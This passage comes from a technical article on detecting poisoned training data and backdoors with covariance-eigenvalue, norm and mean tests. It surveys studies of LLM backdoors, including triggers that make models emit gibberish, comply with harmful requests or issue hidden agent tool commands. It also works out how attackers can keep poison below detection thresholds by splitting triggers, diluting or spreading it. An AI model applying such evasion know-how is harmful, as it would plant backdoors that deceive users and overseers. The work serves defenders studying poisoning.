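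The theorem requires that the signal have no special orientation relative to the noise. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi note that a fixed signal is acceptable if rotating the rows or columns of the noise matrix does not change its distribution. Isotropic Gaussian noise meets this condition, so the choice of poisoned points and the direction of Δ do not matter. Nadler's theorem also allows labels of this kind, since it requires only that the variable multiplying the spike direction have mean zero, variance one and a finite fourth moment. However, it does not include the centring step.

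A fixed matrix of higher rank describes several triggers, and the theorem applies the threshold to each of its singular values separately, so dividing the poisoned points among several triggers can hide them. At a separation of 3.5, a single trigger produces a spike of 0.58, just above the threshold of 0.5. Dividing the same points between two triggers produces spikes of 0.31 and 0.29, both below the threshold.

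### More coordinates than data points

A large network's representation may have more activations than there are images with a given label, which makes γ greater than 1. The sample covariance then has at least p − n eigenvalues equal to zero, because n points cannot vary in more than n directions. The nonzero eigenvalues still fill the range from σ²(1 − √γ)² to σ²(1 + √γ)².

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi state their theorem for matrices with no more rows than columns and apply it to the transpose otherwise. Transposing the data matrix leaves its nonzero singular values unchanged but replaces γ by 1/γ. The theorem also requires noise entries whose variance is one over the larger dimension, so the data must now be divided by σ√p instead of σ√n, which changes θ to θ/√γ. The condition becomes

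θ/√γ > (1/γ)^(1/4),

which is again θ > γ^(1/4). The threshold and the outlier formula are therefore the same on both sides of γ = 1.

With 4,000 activations and 1,000 images, γ is 4. If σ = 1, the edge is at 9 and the threshold is 2, so the poison has to triple the variance along Δ before the spike shows in the sample eigenvalues.

### Unequal noise

All of this assumes that clean points vary equally in every direction. Nadler extends the outlier formula to Gaussian noise whose variance differs between directions. If ρ stands for the variance of a randomly chosen noise direction, a sufficiently large population eigenvalue α has a sample eigenvalue that tends to

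T(α) = α + γα · E[ρ/(α − ρ)].

When all the noise variances equal 1, this is the earlier formula with α = 1 + ℓ. The threshold is the value of α above the noise variances that minimizes T, and that minimum is the edge of the bulk.

Suppose half of the noise directions in the running example have variance 0.5 and the other half 1.5, so the average is still 1. For the spike to show, the total variance along the poisoned direction then has to exceed about 2.03 instead of 1.5, and the edge moves from 2.25 to about 2.83 (both calculated from Nadler's formula). A defender who assumed equal noise would treat any top eigenvalue between 2.25 and 2.83 as an outlier, even though clean data with this noise produce top eigenvalues close to 2.83.

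The effect can be much larger. *Spectrum Is Not Enough* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), a paper on training networks under a formal privacy guarantee, reports thresholds computed numerically for γ = 0.25. When the noise variance was equal in all directions, the threshold was about half that variance. When the variances followed a power law, with a few large and many small, the threshold was about 2.2 times the largest variance.

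Zhang and Wang's measurements on fifteen layers of small trained image classifiers suggest that real features are also far from having equal noise in every direction. The second-largest eigenvalue was 5.3 to 73 times the edge calculated from the average variance of the bulk. On artificial data with equal noise, the same calculation was accurate to about 1%. They conclude that a spike in real features cannot meaningfully be compared with σ²√γ without a model that fits the bulk.

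### Finite samples

The limits hold as p and n go to infinity. In a finite sample, the top eigenvalue of pure noise varies around the edge by an amount of order n^(−2/3), about 0.01 in the running example. An outlier varies more, by an amount of order 1/√n. For a spike of 0.76 in Gaussian data, the formula that Sakuma and Valeau quote gives a standard deviation of about 0.03.

At a separation of 4, the outlier is expected to lie 0.09 above the edge, about three of these standard deviations, so a defender who knew the noise level would usually notice it. At 3.5, the expected distance is 0.01, no more than the variation of pure noise, so the spike would rarely be detectable in a single dataset of this size even though it is above the threshold.

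The top eigenvalue's behaviour also changes gradually around the threshold. Bloemendal and Virág show that when p and n are comparable, the change occurs over a range of spike sizes whose width is of order n^(−1/3). By their scaling, this width is about 0.07 in the running example. The spike of 0.43 is roughly one width below the threshold, so with 4,000 points it may still raise the top eigenvalue slightly.

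Zhang and Wang tested the transition on artificial data with 784 coordinates and 4,096 points, so γ = 0.191. They kept the variance along the spike direction at 1 and reduced the noise variance σ² in all other directions to 1 − s², so their parameter s corresponds to a spike of s²/(1 − s²) times the noise variance. Their theoretical threshold of s = 0.551 corresponds to a spike of 0.44σ², which agrees with √0.191. Their test detected the spike only from about s = 0.7, or 0.96σ², more than twice the threshold.

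Most of this gap comes from the margin their test required above the edge. The outlier formula predicts a top eigenvalue only 1.3% above the edge at s = 0.6 but 14% above it at s = 0.7 (both calculated), so a test with a margin of several per cent will miss the weaker spike even though it is above the threshold. Their measurements otherwise fit the theory well. At s = 0.75 they measured a ratio of 1.26 between the top eigenvalue and the edge, close to the predicted 1.27. When they estimated the threshold from where the eigenvalue crosses the edge, they came within a few per cent of 0.551.

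Nadler shows that a single small dataset can behave irregularly. In one simulation with 600 coordinates, a spike of 4 and noise variance 1, he gradually increased the number of points. The threshold formula requires at least 38 points, and the spike did emerge as the largest eigenvalue. At 77 points, however, a noise eigenvalue briefly came level with it, and the top eigenvector lost most of its correlation with the true direction before recovering. The spike was then 43% above the threshold, but the predicted outlier was at 14.7 and the noise edge at 14.4 (both calculated), a gap that random variation could easily close.

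Guarantees for a fixed p and n are weaker than the asymptotic results. For n no larger than p, Nadler proves bounds on the top eigenvalue that hold with high probability if the spike exceeds roughly σ²[(1 + √γ)² + γ]. When p = n, this is 5σ², five times the BBP threshold. The condition is sufficient, but weaker spikes usually show as well.

### When data points far outnumber coordinates

The noise range shrinks to a single value as p/n goes to zero. Sakuma and Valeau point out that there is then no BBP transition for spikes of fixed size. The sample covariance differs from the population covariance by at most a constant multiple of √(p/n) in any direction, so the sample eigenvalue of each fixed spike tends to its population value σ² + ℓ, and the spike becomes visible.

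Suppose the poison in the running example shifts the mean by 3 within just 10 activations, and the defender examines only those 10. The spike is still 0.43, but γ is now 0.0025. This puts the edge at 1.10 and the outlier at 1.44, close to the population eigenvalue of 1.43. The defender can now clearly see the effect of the 200 poisoned points, which was hidden when the sample covariance included all 1,000 activations.

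The result is for spikes that stay the same size as the data grow. Bloemendal and Virág's theorem also covers p much smaller than n, as long as both go to infinity, and the critical spike in that case is still σ²√(p/n). An attacker can therefore keep the spike out of the top eigenvalue, however much data the defender collects, by reducing the poison fraction or the separation as the dataset grows so that ℓ stays below this value.

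## Trading poison rate, separation, dimension and sample size

In the two-group model, the poison's eigenvalue leaves the bulk when

ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² > σ²√(p/n).

An attacker controls ε and, to some extent, Δ. A defender sets p by choosing which activations to examine, and n by choosing which data points to examine. Solving the inequality for each quantity in turn, with the others fixed, gives the threshold at which the poison becomes detectable. All figures for the running example in this section are calculated from the model.

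### Solving for each quantity

Dividing by ε(1 − ε) and taking the square root gives the critical separation:

‖Δ‖ > σ(p/n)^(1/4) / √(ε(1 − ε)).

With 5% poison in the running example, the right-hand side is √(0.5/0.0475) = 3.24. This is small compared with the typical distance of clean points from their mean, which is about √1,000 ≈ 32. It is also less than a third of the separation of about 11 that Tran and colleagues' theorem requires at the same poison fraction.

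The inequality is quadratic in ε. The smallest visible poison fraction is

ε = (1 − √(1 − 4σ²√γ/‖Δ‖²)) / 2.

At a separation of 4, the threshold poison rate is 3.2%, or about 129 of the 4,000 points. When ε is small, 1 − ε is close to 1 and the formula reduces to ε ≈ σ²√γ/‖Δ‖², which gives 3.1%, or 125 points. The quadratic has a second root at 96.8% because the covariance stays the same when the two groups swap sizes.

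If ‖Δ‖² is below 4σ²√γ, the number under the root is negative and no poison fraction produces an outlier, because ε(1 − ε) is never larger than 1/4. In the running example this happens at separations below 1.41, where an attacker could poison half of the data without producing an outlier. At a separation of 1.41, the two groups overlap so heavily that even a defender who knew the direction of Δ and cut halfway between the means would misclassify about 24% of the points.

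The sample size must satisfy

n > pσ⁴ / (ε²(1 − ε)²‖Δ‖⁴),

and the same inequality read the other way limits the dimension to nε²(1 − ε)²‖Δ‖⁴/σ⁴. The table gives the results for the running example. The last two columns assume a separation of 4.

| Poison fraction | Poisoned points among 4,000 | Critical separation | Points needed when p = 1,000 | Largest dimension when n = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
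| 1% | 40 | 7.11 | 39,900 | 100 |
| 2% | 80 | 5.05 | 10,200 | 393 |
| 3.2% | 129 | 4.00 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 200 | 3.24 | 1,730 | 2,310 |
| 10% | 400 | 2.36 | 480 | 8,290 |

At exactly these values the top eigenvalue is still at the edge of the bulk, so detection needs a somewhat larger spike. With 5% poison and a separation of 4, where the outlier is usually noticeable, the spike is about 1.5 times the threshold. Getting the same margin in other cases takes either √1.5 ≈ 1.22 times the critical separation or 1.5² = 2.25 times the required sample size. For 1% poison at a separation of 4, a defender would then want about 90,000 points instead of 39,900.

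### Exchange rates

For small ε, the required sample size is approximately pσ⁴/(ε²‖Δ‖⁴). Halving the poison rate therefore quadruples the required sample size, doubling the separation divides it by sixteen, and doubling the dimension doubles it.

The first rate is approximate because of the factor 1 − ε. Reducing the poison fraction from 5% to 2.5% multiplies the required sample size by 3.8. The second rate is exact at any poison fraction.

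Separation matters most because the required sample size is inversely proportional to its fourth power. If the separation is 10% larger, the defender needs about 32% less data. The choice of representation is therefore important, since a layer that separates the groups slightly better can help as much as thousands of extra data points. Separation affects the threshold only through the ratio ‖Δ‖/σ, so a layer that doubles both the separation and the noise gains nothing.

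### Reducing the dimension

The threshold is proportional to √p, so examining fewer activations lowers it. But projecting the data onto fewer dimensions also removes part of Δ. Suppose the defender keeps q of the p dimensions, and these contain a share r of ‖Δ‖². The spike shrinks by the factor r and the threshold by √(q/p), so the projection helps only if

r > √(q/p).

A quarter of the dimensions must therefore contain more than half of the squared separation. In the earlier example, the whole shift lay within 10 of the 1,000 activations, so keeping only those 10 made the ratio of spike to threshold ten times larger.

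Keeping a random subset of the dimensions makes the poison harder to detect. Suppose Δ is spread evenly over the 1,000 activations and the defender keeps 250 of them. At a separation of 4 and 5% poison, the spike falls from 0.76 to 0.19, while the threshold falls only from 0.5 to 0.25. The spike is now below the threshold, so it can't be distinguished from the bulk.

Reducing the dimension by PCA on the same data doesn't help either, because projecting onto the top 100 sample eigenvectors leaves the 100 largest sample eigenvalues unchanged. It can also mislead a defender who then applies the formula for 100 dimensions. That formula puts the edge at 1.34, but clean data would still have a top eigenvalue near 2.25, because the projection selected the directions in which the noise happened to be largest. The defender has to choose the dimensions without using the noise in the sample under test,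 for example from separate data or from knowledge of the network.

### A fixed number of poisoned points

The required sample size assumes that the poison fraction stays the same as the dataset grows. This would be the case if poison kept arriving at a constant rate, and the ratio of spike to threshold would then increase as √n. If an attacker instead inserts one batch of k points and all later data are clean, ε = k/n falls as the dataset grows. For small ε the condition becomes

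‖Δ‖ > σ(pn)^(1/4) / √k.

The critical separation now increases with n, because adding clean data shrinks the spike faster than it lowers the threshold. The spike is diluted in proportion to 1/n, while the better covariance estimate lowers the threshold in proportion to 1/√n. The table shows the effect for 200 poisoned points at a separation of 4 in 1,000 dimensions.

| Data points | Poison fraction | Spike | Threshold | Critical separation |
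|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 33% | 3.56 | 1.29 | 2.41 |
| 2,000 | 10% | 1.44 | 0.71 | 2.80 |
| 4,000 | 5% | 0.76 | 0.50 | 3.24 |
| 9,800 | 2% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 4.00 |
| 40,000 | 0.5% | 0.08 | 0.16 | 5.64 |
| 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 10.0 |

The 200 poisoned points that produce an outlier in a dataset of 4,000 no longer do so once the dataset grows past about 9,800. Adding clean points helps at first, because the poisoned group is hard to distinguish when there are very few clean points to compare it with. For a fixed number of poisoned points k, the ratio of spike to threshold is proportional to (1 − k/n)/√n, which is largest at n = 3k, when a third of the data is poisoned. After that, each added clean point makes the poison harder to detect in the covariance.

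Solving for k instead gives the number of points an attacker can hide, approximately σ²√(pn)/‖Δ‖², which grows with the square root of the dataset size. At a separation of 4, an attacker can hide about 125 points among 4,000 and about 1,250 among 400,000.

The theorem of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi still applies when a few points carry nearly all of the signal. The rotational symmetry of the noise is again enough, because a rotation can spread a signal concentrated on 200 points over the whole sample. If k stays fixed while p and n grow together, ‖Δ‖ has to grow as √n for the theorem's limit to apply, and the critical separation grows at the same rate.

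A defender has one dataset, not a sequence of growing ones, so in the last rows of the table, where p/n is close to zero, it is unclear whether to treat the ratio as fixed or as shrinking with n. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Fundamental Limits of Low-Rank Matrix Estimation with Diverging Aspect Ratios*, give a similar example of 100 points in 1,000 dimensions, which could belong to a sequence with p = 10n or to one with p = n^(3/2). They find that both sequences predict the same best achievable estimation error, although part of their proof leaves a gap between p = n^(6/5) and p = n³. Their analysis includes the two-group mixture with unequal shares, and the weak signals they study correspond to a squared separation of order σ²√(p/n), the same scaling as the BBP threshold. They keep the share of each group fixed, so their result supports using p/n for a single dataset but does not directly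 cover a shrinking poison fraction.

### Attacks that need a near-constant number of documents

The fixed-count case matters in practice because some backdoors seem to need a certain number of poisoned examples rather than a certain share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this, by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter (a token is a word or part of a word), so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

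The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To separate the effects of data quantity and model size, they also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, producing 72 models.

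The measure of success was the increase in perplexity (how unpredictable text is) when the trigger was added to 300 test prompts. An increase above 50 meant noticeable degradation. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, while 100 did not reliably backdoor any model. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

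The attack's timing also depended on the number of poisoned documents. According to Anthropic's account of the study, the 600-million-parameter model began producing gibberish after training on roughly 150 to 250 of them, whether the total amount of training text was half the usual, the usual or double.

Souly and colleagues found similar results for fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model with a smaller dataset. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

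The number of poisoned examples needed varies a lot between attacks. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a threshold of around 50 when fine-tuning models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. *SilentCall* (2026), which studied backdoors that make an AI agent issue hidden commands to its tools, found none that worked reliably with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when poison made up about half of the data. Reliable backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Near the boundary, whether the backdoor worked depended on the random seed.

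For harder behaviours, 250 documents may be far too few. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent carry out an attacker's command even after further training on clean data. All five of their runs with 250 poisoned documents had a success rate of zero. None of the five was repeated, and the 2025 experiment differed in using a simpler behaviour and measuring it before any further training. The result is still a good reason not to treat 250 as a general constant.

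The number of poisoned samples does not determine every effect of poisoning either. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted larger shares of the training data and found that the model's predictions of clean text worsened roughly as a power of the poison rate. Dilution matters less for backdoors, perhaps because a backdoor involves a rare input that hardly appears in clean data.

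Souly and colleagues measured attack success but did not measure how far apart poisoned and clean documents lie in the models' representations. The implications of their result for a covariance test depend on this separation. If the separation, the noise and the number of activations stayed the same from the smallest model to the largest, a fixed number of poisoned documents would become harder to detect, because the critical separation grows as n^(1/4).

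As a rough calculation, suppose clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones, about 1,680 tokens, and the defender examines 1,000 activations per document. The smallest model then trains on about 7 million documents and the largest on about 155 million. The critical separation for 250 poisoned documents is about 18σ for the smallest model and 40σ for the largest. A document 40σ from the clean mean would stand out by its distance alone, so a test of individual points would find it more easily than a covariance test.

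The separation may well change with model size. A larger model might represent the trigger more distinctly, which would counteract the dilution. But it also usually has more activations, which would raise the critical separation further. The success rates do not show which effect is stronger.

### How attack strength trades against poison rate

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculate a similar trade-off for the success of an attack. Their attacker shifts a fraction π of the examples in one class by a vector of length α and changes their labels. They ask how large α must be to reach a given success rate as π becomes small.

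In a linear classifier, which cannot learn new features, the trigger strength α needed for success grows as π^(−1/2), where π is the poison fraction. Reducing the poison fraction a hundredfold therefore requires a trigger ten times as strong. This scaling keeps πα² constant, and πα² also determines the spike when ε is small. With p and n fixed, the required trigger strength and the critical separation then change at the same rate as π varies.

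Learned features change how much stronger the trigger must be to offset a lower poison rate. Seddik and Seddik study a single artificial neuron that also responds to the square of the input along one direction, chosen to match the trigger as closely as possible. The required trigger strength α then grows only as π^(−1/4). If the poison rate falls a hundredfold, the trigger must be about 3.2 times as strong, so πα² falls to a tenth of its previous value. If separation is proportional to trigger strength, the spike also falls to a tenth, while the detection threshold stays the same. In their experiments on synthetic data and three image datasets, networks that learned features needed a weaker trigger at every poison fraction tested.

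They present this mechanism as consistent with the near-constant number of poisoned documents. It makes attacks with small poison fractions easier, but it does not by itself produce a constant number. Their neuron learns from the distribution itself, not from a finite sample, so a trigger of fixed strength still requires poisoning a fixed fraction of the data. If the dataset were 22 times as large and the number of poisoned points stayed the same, the trigger would have to be about 2.2 times as strong. Some other effect, such as larger models learning more from each example, would have to make up the difference.

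### Examining each label separately

Poison that is undetectable in a whole dataset can be detectable in a subset with less clean data. Suppose a dataset consists of K equally large groups, such as the images under each label, and all of the poison is in one of them. Examining that group alone multiplies the poison fraction by K and divides the number of points by K. If the poison fraction is still small within the group, the spike becomes about K times larger and the threshold √K times larger, so the ratio of spike to threshold grows by a factor of about √K. The exact factor is √K(1 − Kε)/(1 − ε), where ε is the poison fraction of the whole dataset.

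Suppose the 4,000 points of the running example all have one of the ten labels in a dataset of 40,000, and the other nine labels contain no poison. At a separation of 4, the 200 poisoned points give a spike of 0.08 in the whole dataset, about half the threshold of 0.16. Within their own label, the spike is 0.76 and the threshold is 0.5. The ratio of spike to threshold is therefore 3.0 times higher within the label, slightly less than √10 ≈ 3.2 because the poisoned fraction there, 5%, is not negligible. For the 250 marked planes in CIFAR-10, examining only the images labelled "bird" also improves the ratio by a factor of about 3.0.

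This understates the benefit in real data, because clean points with different labels have different means. The differences between birds, planes and trucks produce large spikes of their own when a defender examines all labels together, and examining one label at a time removes those spikes.

The gain depends on the poison being concentrated. If a group contains a share g of the data and a share s of the poison, examining it alone multiplies the ratio by about s/√g. With ten equal labels, examining one alone therefore helps only if it contains more than about 32% of the poison. If an attacker spreads the poison evenly over all ten, the ratio in each label is √10 times smaller. If the shift is the same under every label, the defender can subtract each label's mean from its points and then examine all the points together, which removes the differences between labels but keeps the full sample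 size.

Text collected from the web has no such labels, but a defender could group it by website or date. Suppose all 250 poisoned documents came from one website that contributed 10,000 documents. With 1,000 activations per document, the critical separation within that website would be 3.6σ, compared with about 40σ for the whole training set of the largest model. An attacker can avoid this by spreading the documents over many websites, but would then have to get text onto all of them.

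## Tests that use point norms, total variance or a clean mean

Besides the top eigenvalue, poison changes the lengths of the points, the total variance and the overall mean. A defender can test each of these using the same data, and each test has its own critical separation. Which test is most sensitive depends mainly on the number of poisoned points. All figures below for the running example are calculated from the two-group model with σ = 1.

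### The length of each point

In the norm test, the defender computes each point's squared distance from the clean mean and looks for unusually large values. If the poison fraction is small, the defender can use the sample mean instead, because it is close to the clean mean.

For a clean point in the running example, the squared distance is a sum of 1,000 squared Gaussian numbers. Its average is p = 1,000 and its standard deviation is √(2p) ≈ 45. For a poisoned point, the average is higher by ‖Δ‖².

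Among 4,000 clean points, some will lie far above 1,000 by chance. Laurent, Marteau and Maugis-Rabusseau (2015), in *Multidimensional two-component Gaussian mixtures detection*, give a standard bound on how far. The probability that a clean squared distance exceeds p + 2√(px) + 2x is at most e^(−x), for any positive x. Setting x to log n (the natural logarithm) makes this probability at most 1/n, so on average no more than one clean point in the whole dataset exceeds the limit. A poisoned point therefore stands out roughly when

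‖Δ‖² > σ²[2√(p log n) + 2 log n].

The right-hand side is about 199 in the running example, which gives a critical separation of 14.1. The bound is cautious, because the largest of 4,000 clean values is typically about 1,170 and a clean dataset has only about a 5% chance of containing any value above 1,199. A poisoned point at the critical separation exceeds 1,199 about half the time.

This critical separation does not depend on ε, because the defender judges each point separately. For k poisoned points, the eigenvalue test has a critical separation of about √(2,000/k), which is 45 for one point and 14.1 for ten. The norm test is therefore more sensitive only below about ten poisoned points. This crossover hardly depends on the dimension, since both critical values of ‖Δ‖² grow roughly as √p. The crossover increases with the dataset size n, approximately as √n/(2√(log n)).

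In very large datasets, the norm test can detect much smaller separations than the eigenvalue test. In the earlier rough calculation for 250 poisoned documents among about 155 million, the eigenvalue test had a critical separation of about 40σ. The norm test has a critical separation of 17.7σ, only slightly higher than its value with 4,000 points.

The test's main weakness is that it includes the noise from all 1,000 directions. If the defender knew the direction of Δ, a cut at √(2 log n) ≈ 4.1 along that direction would be enough. The test also relies on clean points having nearly equal lengths. If a clean image produced activations 10% larger than usual, its squared length would be about 210 higher, enough to flag it as poisoned.

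### The total variance

Averaging the points' squared distances from the sample mean lets many small increases add up. This average equals the sum of the eigenvalues of the sample covariance. Its population value is pσ² + ℓ, so the poison adds exactly ℓ. For clean data its standard deviation is σ²√(2p/n), or about 0.71 in the running example.

If the defender knows σ² and requires an increase of three standard deviations, the spike has to satisfy

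ℓ > 3σ²√(2p/n).

This is the BBP threshold multiplied by 3√2 ≈ 4.2, for all p and n. In the running example, the total-variance test needs a spike of 2.12, while the BBP threshold is 0.5. With 5% poison, these correspond to critical separations of 6.7 and 3.24.

The total variance carries some information about weaker spikes. A spike of exactly 0.5 raises it by 0.7 standard deviations, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the poison about 17% of the time.

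In practice, it is hard to know σ² accurately enough. If the defender's value is wrong by 0.2%, the expected total for clean data is wrong by 2, almost as much as the spike the test is meant to detect. The same error would move the edge of the bulk by less than 0.005. A defender could estimate σ² from a clean reference sample, but with 4,000 reference points, the standard deviation of the comparison rises to 1.0 and the required spike rises to 3.

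The one-dimensional version of this test is much more sensitive. In *Non-asymptotic detection of two-component mixtures with unknown means*, Laurent, Marteau and Maugis-Rabusseau (2016) test for a mixture of two groups on a line by comparing the sample variance with the known variance of a single group. They prove that the test can detect ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² of order 1/√n when the separation stays below a fixed limit, and that for Gaussian data no test can improve on this order. The test also works for non-Gaussian noise with a finite fourth moment. With 4,000 points, three standard deviations of the sample variance correspond to a spike of 0.067, so a defender who knew the direction of Δ in advance could detect 5% poison at a separation of about 1.2.

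Laurent and colleagues point out that the variance test fails when the smaller group makes up a share far below 1/√n. They propose comparing the k-th largest value with the k-th smallest for several values of k. Small values of k are sensitive to a few distant points, and large values to a larger group nearby. Trying several values raises the critical ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² by a factor of order √(log log n).

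### The position of the mean

Poison moves the overall mean by εΔ. If the defender knows the clean mean μ, the natural test statistic is n‖x̄ − μ‖²/σ². For clean data it has the same distribution as the squared length of a single clean point, with mean p and standard deviation √(2p). Poison adds about nε²‖Δ‖²/σ². At three standard deviations, the condition for detection is

ε‖Δ‖ > σ√(3√(2p)/n).

In the running example, the mean has to move by 0.18 for the clean-mean test to detect the poison, which at 5% poison means a separation of 3.66. The eigenvalue test's critical separation is slightly lower, at 3.24. But doubling the number of poisoned points halves the clean-mean test's critical separation and reduces the eigenvalue test's only by a factor of about √2. The clean-mean test has the lower critical separation once there are more than about 4.2√n poisoned points, or 268 in the running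 example. Keeping the factor 1 − ε in the spike lowers that number to 251.

Laurent and colleagues (2015) analyse this test with an exactly known clean distribution and a poison fraction that may shrink as the sample grows. For separations below a fixed limit, they prove that reliable detection requires ε‖Δ‖ to be at least of order p^(1/4)/√n, and that the clean-mean test achieves this order. The poison fraction must then be at least of order 1/√n, which is also the order at which the clean-mean test overtakes the eigenvalue test. With a smaller poison fraction, detection requires separations above the theorem's limit, so the eigenvalue and norm tests can do better there without contradicting the theorem.

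The clean-mean test is poor at finding the poisoned points because, at its critical separation, the shift of the sample mean is mostly noise and makes an angle of about 70 degrees with Δ. Laurent and colleagues also study a variant that looks at individual points. They use half of the sample to estimate the direction of the shift, project the other half onto that direction and examine the most extreme values. Their guarantee for this variant requires ε‖Δ‖ to be larger by a factor of order √(log log n).

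### When the clean mean is only an estimate

A defender usually has to estimate the clean mean from a reference sample of m trusted points, which adds noise. Chen and Qin (2010), in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing*, developed a test that suits this setting, though they designed it to compare gene activity between two groups of patients. They estimate the squared distance between the two means from inner products of different data points, leaving out the product of each point with itself. Including those products would add a large noise term, which the defender could subtract only with a precise value of σ². The test also works when p is larger than n, unlike Hotelling's classical test, which requires inverting the sample covariance.

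For isotropic noise, Chen and Qin's variance formula gives the estimate a standard deviation of about σ²√(2p)(1/n + 1/m). The critical value of ‖Δ‖² is therefore 1 + n/m times what it would be if the clean mean were known. The table shows the effect in the running example.

| Clean reference points | Critical separation at 5% poison | Poisoned points needed to overtake the eigenvalue test |
|---|---|---|
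| Unlimited | 3.66 | 251 |
| 40,000 | 3.84 | 275 |
| 4,000 | 5.18 | 473 |
| 1,000 | 8.19 | 1,005 |

With 1,000 trusted points, the clean-mean test is better only if more than a quarter of the suspect data is poisoned. A larger reference sample reduces the noise but not any harmless difference between its mean and that of the clean suspect data. Even with an unlimited reference sample, a difference of 0.006 in each of the 1,000 activations would reach the detection limit. The eigenvalue test avoids this problem because the defender subtracts the suspect data's own mean.

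### Which test for how many poisoned points

The next table compares critical separations for 4,000 points. The values for the total-variance and clean-mean tests use three standard deviations and assume that σ² and μ are known exactly. The norm test's values use distances from the clean mean, and the eigenvalue column gives the BBP threshold.

| Poisoned points | Norm | Total variance | Clean mean | Top eigenvalue |
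|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 | 92.1 | 733 | 44.7 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 29.2 | 73.3 | 14.2 |
| 40 | 14.1 | 14.6 | 18.3 | 7.11 |
| 200 | 14.1 | 6.68 | 3.66 | 3.24 |
| 400 | 14.1 | 4.85 | 1.83 | 2.36 |
| 1,000 | 14.1 | 3.36 | 0.73 | 1.63 |

The norm test is best for fewer than about ten poisoned points, the eigenvalue test for about ten to 250, and the clean-mean test above that. Without an accurate clean mean, the eigenvalue test is also best above 250. It needs no clean reference in this model, because it uses the sample mean and can estimate σ² well from the other eigenvalues.

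The comparison slightly favors the eigenvalue test. If the outlier is noticeable only when the spike is at least 1.5 times the BBP threshold, the eigenvalue test is best between about 15 and 170 poisoned points. With 200 poisoned points and a separation of 3.5, the clean-mean statistic is 2.7 standard deviations above its clean average, but the top eigenvalue would rarely reveal the poison.

The total-variance test is never the best in the table, but it has an advantage when the trigger changes from image to image. If the shifts of 200 poisoned points average to zero and spread evenly over all directions, the total variance still rises by ε times the average squared shift, so this test detects shifts of length 6.5 or more. The clean-mean test would miss two equally large poisoned groups with opposite shifts, but the eigenvalue test would not.

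### Known and unknown covariance

Verzelen and Arias-Castro assume that the defender knows the within-group covariance but not the clean mean, and that the poison fraction stays fixed as p and n grow. For isotropic noise with σ = 1 and a shift spread over all coordinates, they prove that no test is reliable if ‖Δ‖² is much smaller than √(p/n). A test based on the top eigenvalue is reliable once ‖Δ‖² exceeds a constant multiple of √(p/n), which agrees with the BBP threshold.

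The constant in their proof is much larger than the BBP theory requires. They declare a mixture when the top eigenvalue exceeds 1 + γ + 12√γ, whereas the edge of the bulk is at 1 + γ + 2√γ. In the running example, these values are 7.25 and 2.25, and a spike would have to be about 6 to reach their cutoff.

The other tests are also consistent with their result. At a fixed poison fraction, the total-variance test also requires ‖Δ‖² of order √(p/n), and the norm test requires more, about √(p log n). The clean-mean test requires only about √p/n, a factor of √n below their limit, because it uses the clean mean, which their tests do not have. Their proof positions the two groups so that the overall mean is the same as in clean data, so the clean-mean test would find nothing in that case. Because their poison fraction is fixed, their result is not a check on the crossovers at small numbers of poisoned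 points.

If the shift is confined to a few coordinates, tests that look for those coordinates can detect weaker poison. In *Phase Transitions for High Dimensional Clustering and Related Problems*, Jin, Ke and Wang (2015) work out the limits for two equal groups.

Detection is harder when the covariance Σ within each group is unknown, because the defender must then rely on the shape of the data instead of the eigenvalues of the sample covariance. Verzelen and Arias-Castro measure the signal by ‖Δ‖⁴/(ΔᵀΣΔ), which equals ‖Δ‖²/σ² for isotropic noise. When p is much smaller than n, the smallest detectable signal is of order (p/n)^(1/3) for groups of unequal size and (p/n)^(1/4) for groups of equal size, compared with (p/n)^(1/2) when Σ is known.

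Under these rates, detecting a signal half as strong requires four times as much data if the defender knows the covariance. If the defender doesn't know it, detection requires eight times as much data for unequal groups and sixteen times as much for equal ones. When p is much larger than n, the signal needed to detect equal groups with an unknown covariance grows exponentially with p/n.

The eigenvalue test needs no clean mean, but it does require knowing the form of the clean covariance. In the two-group model, the clean covariance is isotropic and only σ² is unknown. Verzelen and Arias-Castro also consider an intermediate case where the coordinates are independent within each group but have different, unknown variances. They propose dividing the sample variance along each direction by the value it would have if the coordinates were uncorrelated, and taking the largest ratio. This works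 at the same rate as with a known covariance, provided the shift is not concentrated almost entirely on one coordinate. When the search covers all directions, the largest ratio is the top eigenvalue of the sample correlation matrix, which a defender can compute as easily as the top eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix.

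## What any test can find below the threshold

Below the BBP threshold, the top sample eigenvalue converges to the same value with or without poison. Nadakuditi and Edelman concluded in 2008 that the threshold is the fundamental limit for any test based on the sample eigenvalues. Onatski, Moreira and Hallin (2013), in *Asymptotic Power of Sphericity Tests for High-Dimensional Data*, call this view overly pessimistic. The disagreement is partly about what counts as detection.

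### Reliable detection and partial power

A test for poison can raise a false alarm on clean data or miss poison that is present. We call a test reliable if both error rates go to zero as the dataset grows. Banks, Moore, Vershynin and colleagues (2017) use this criterion for detection in *Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization*.

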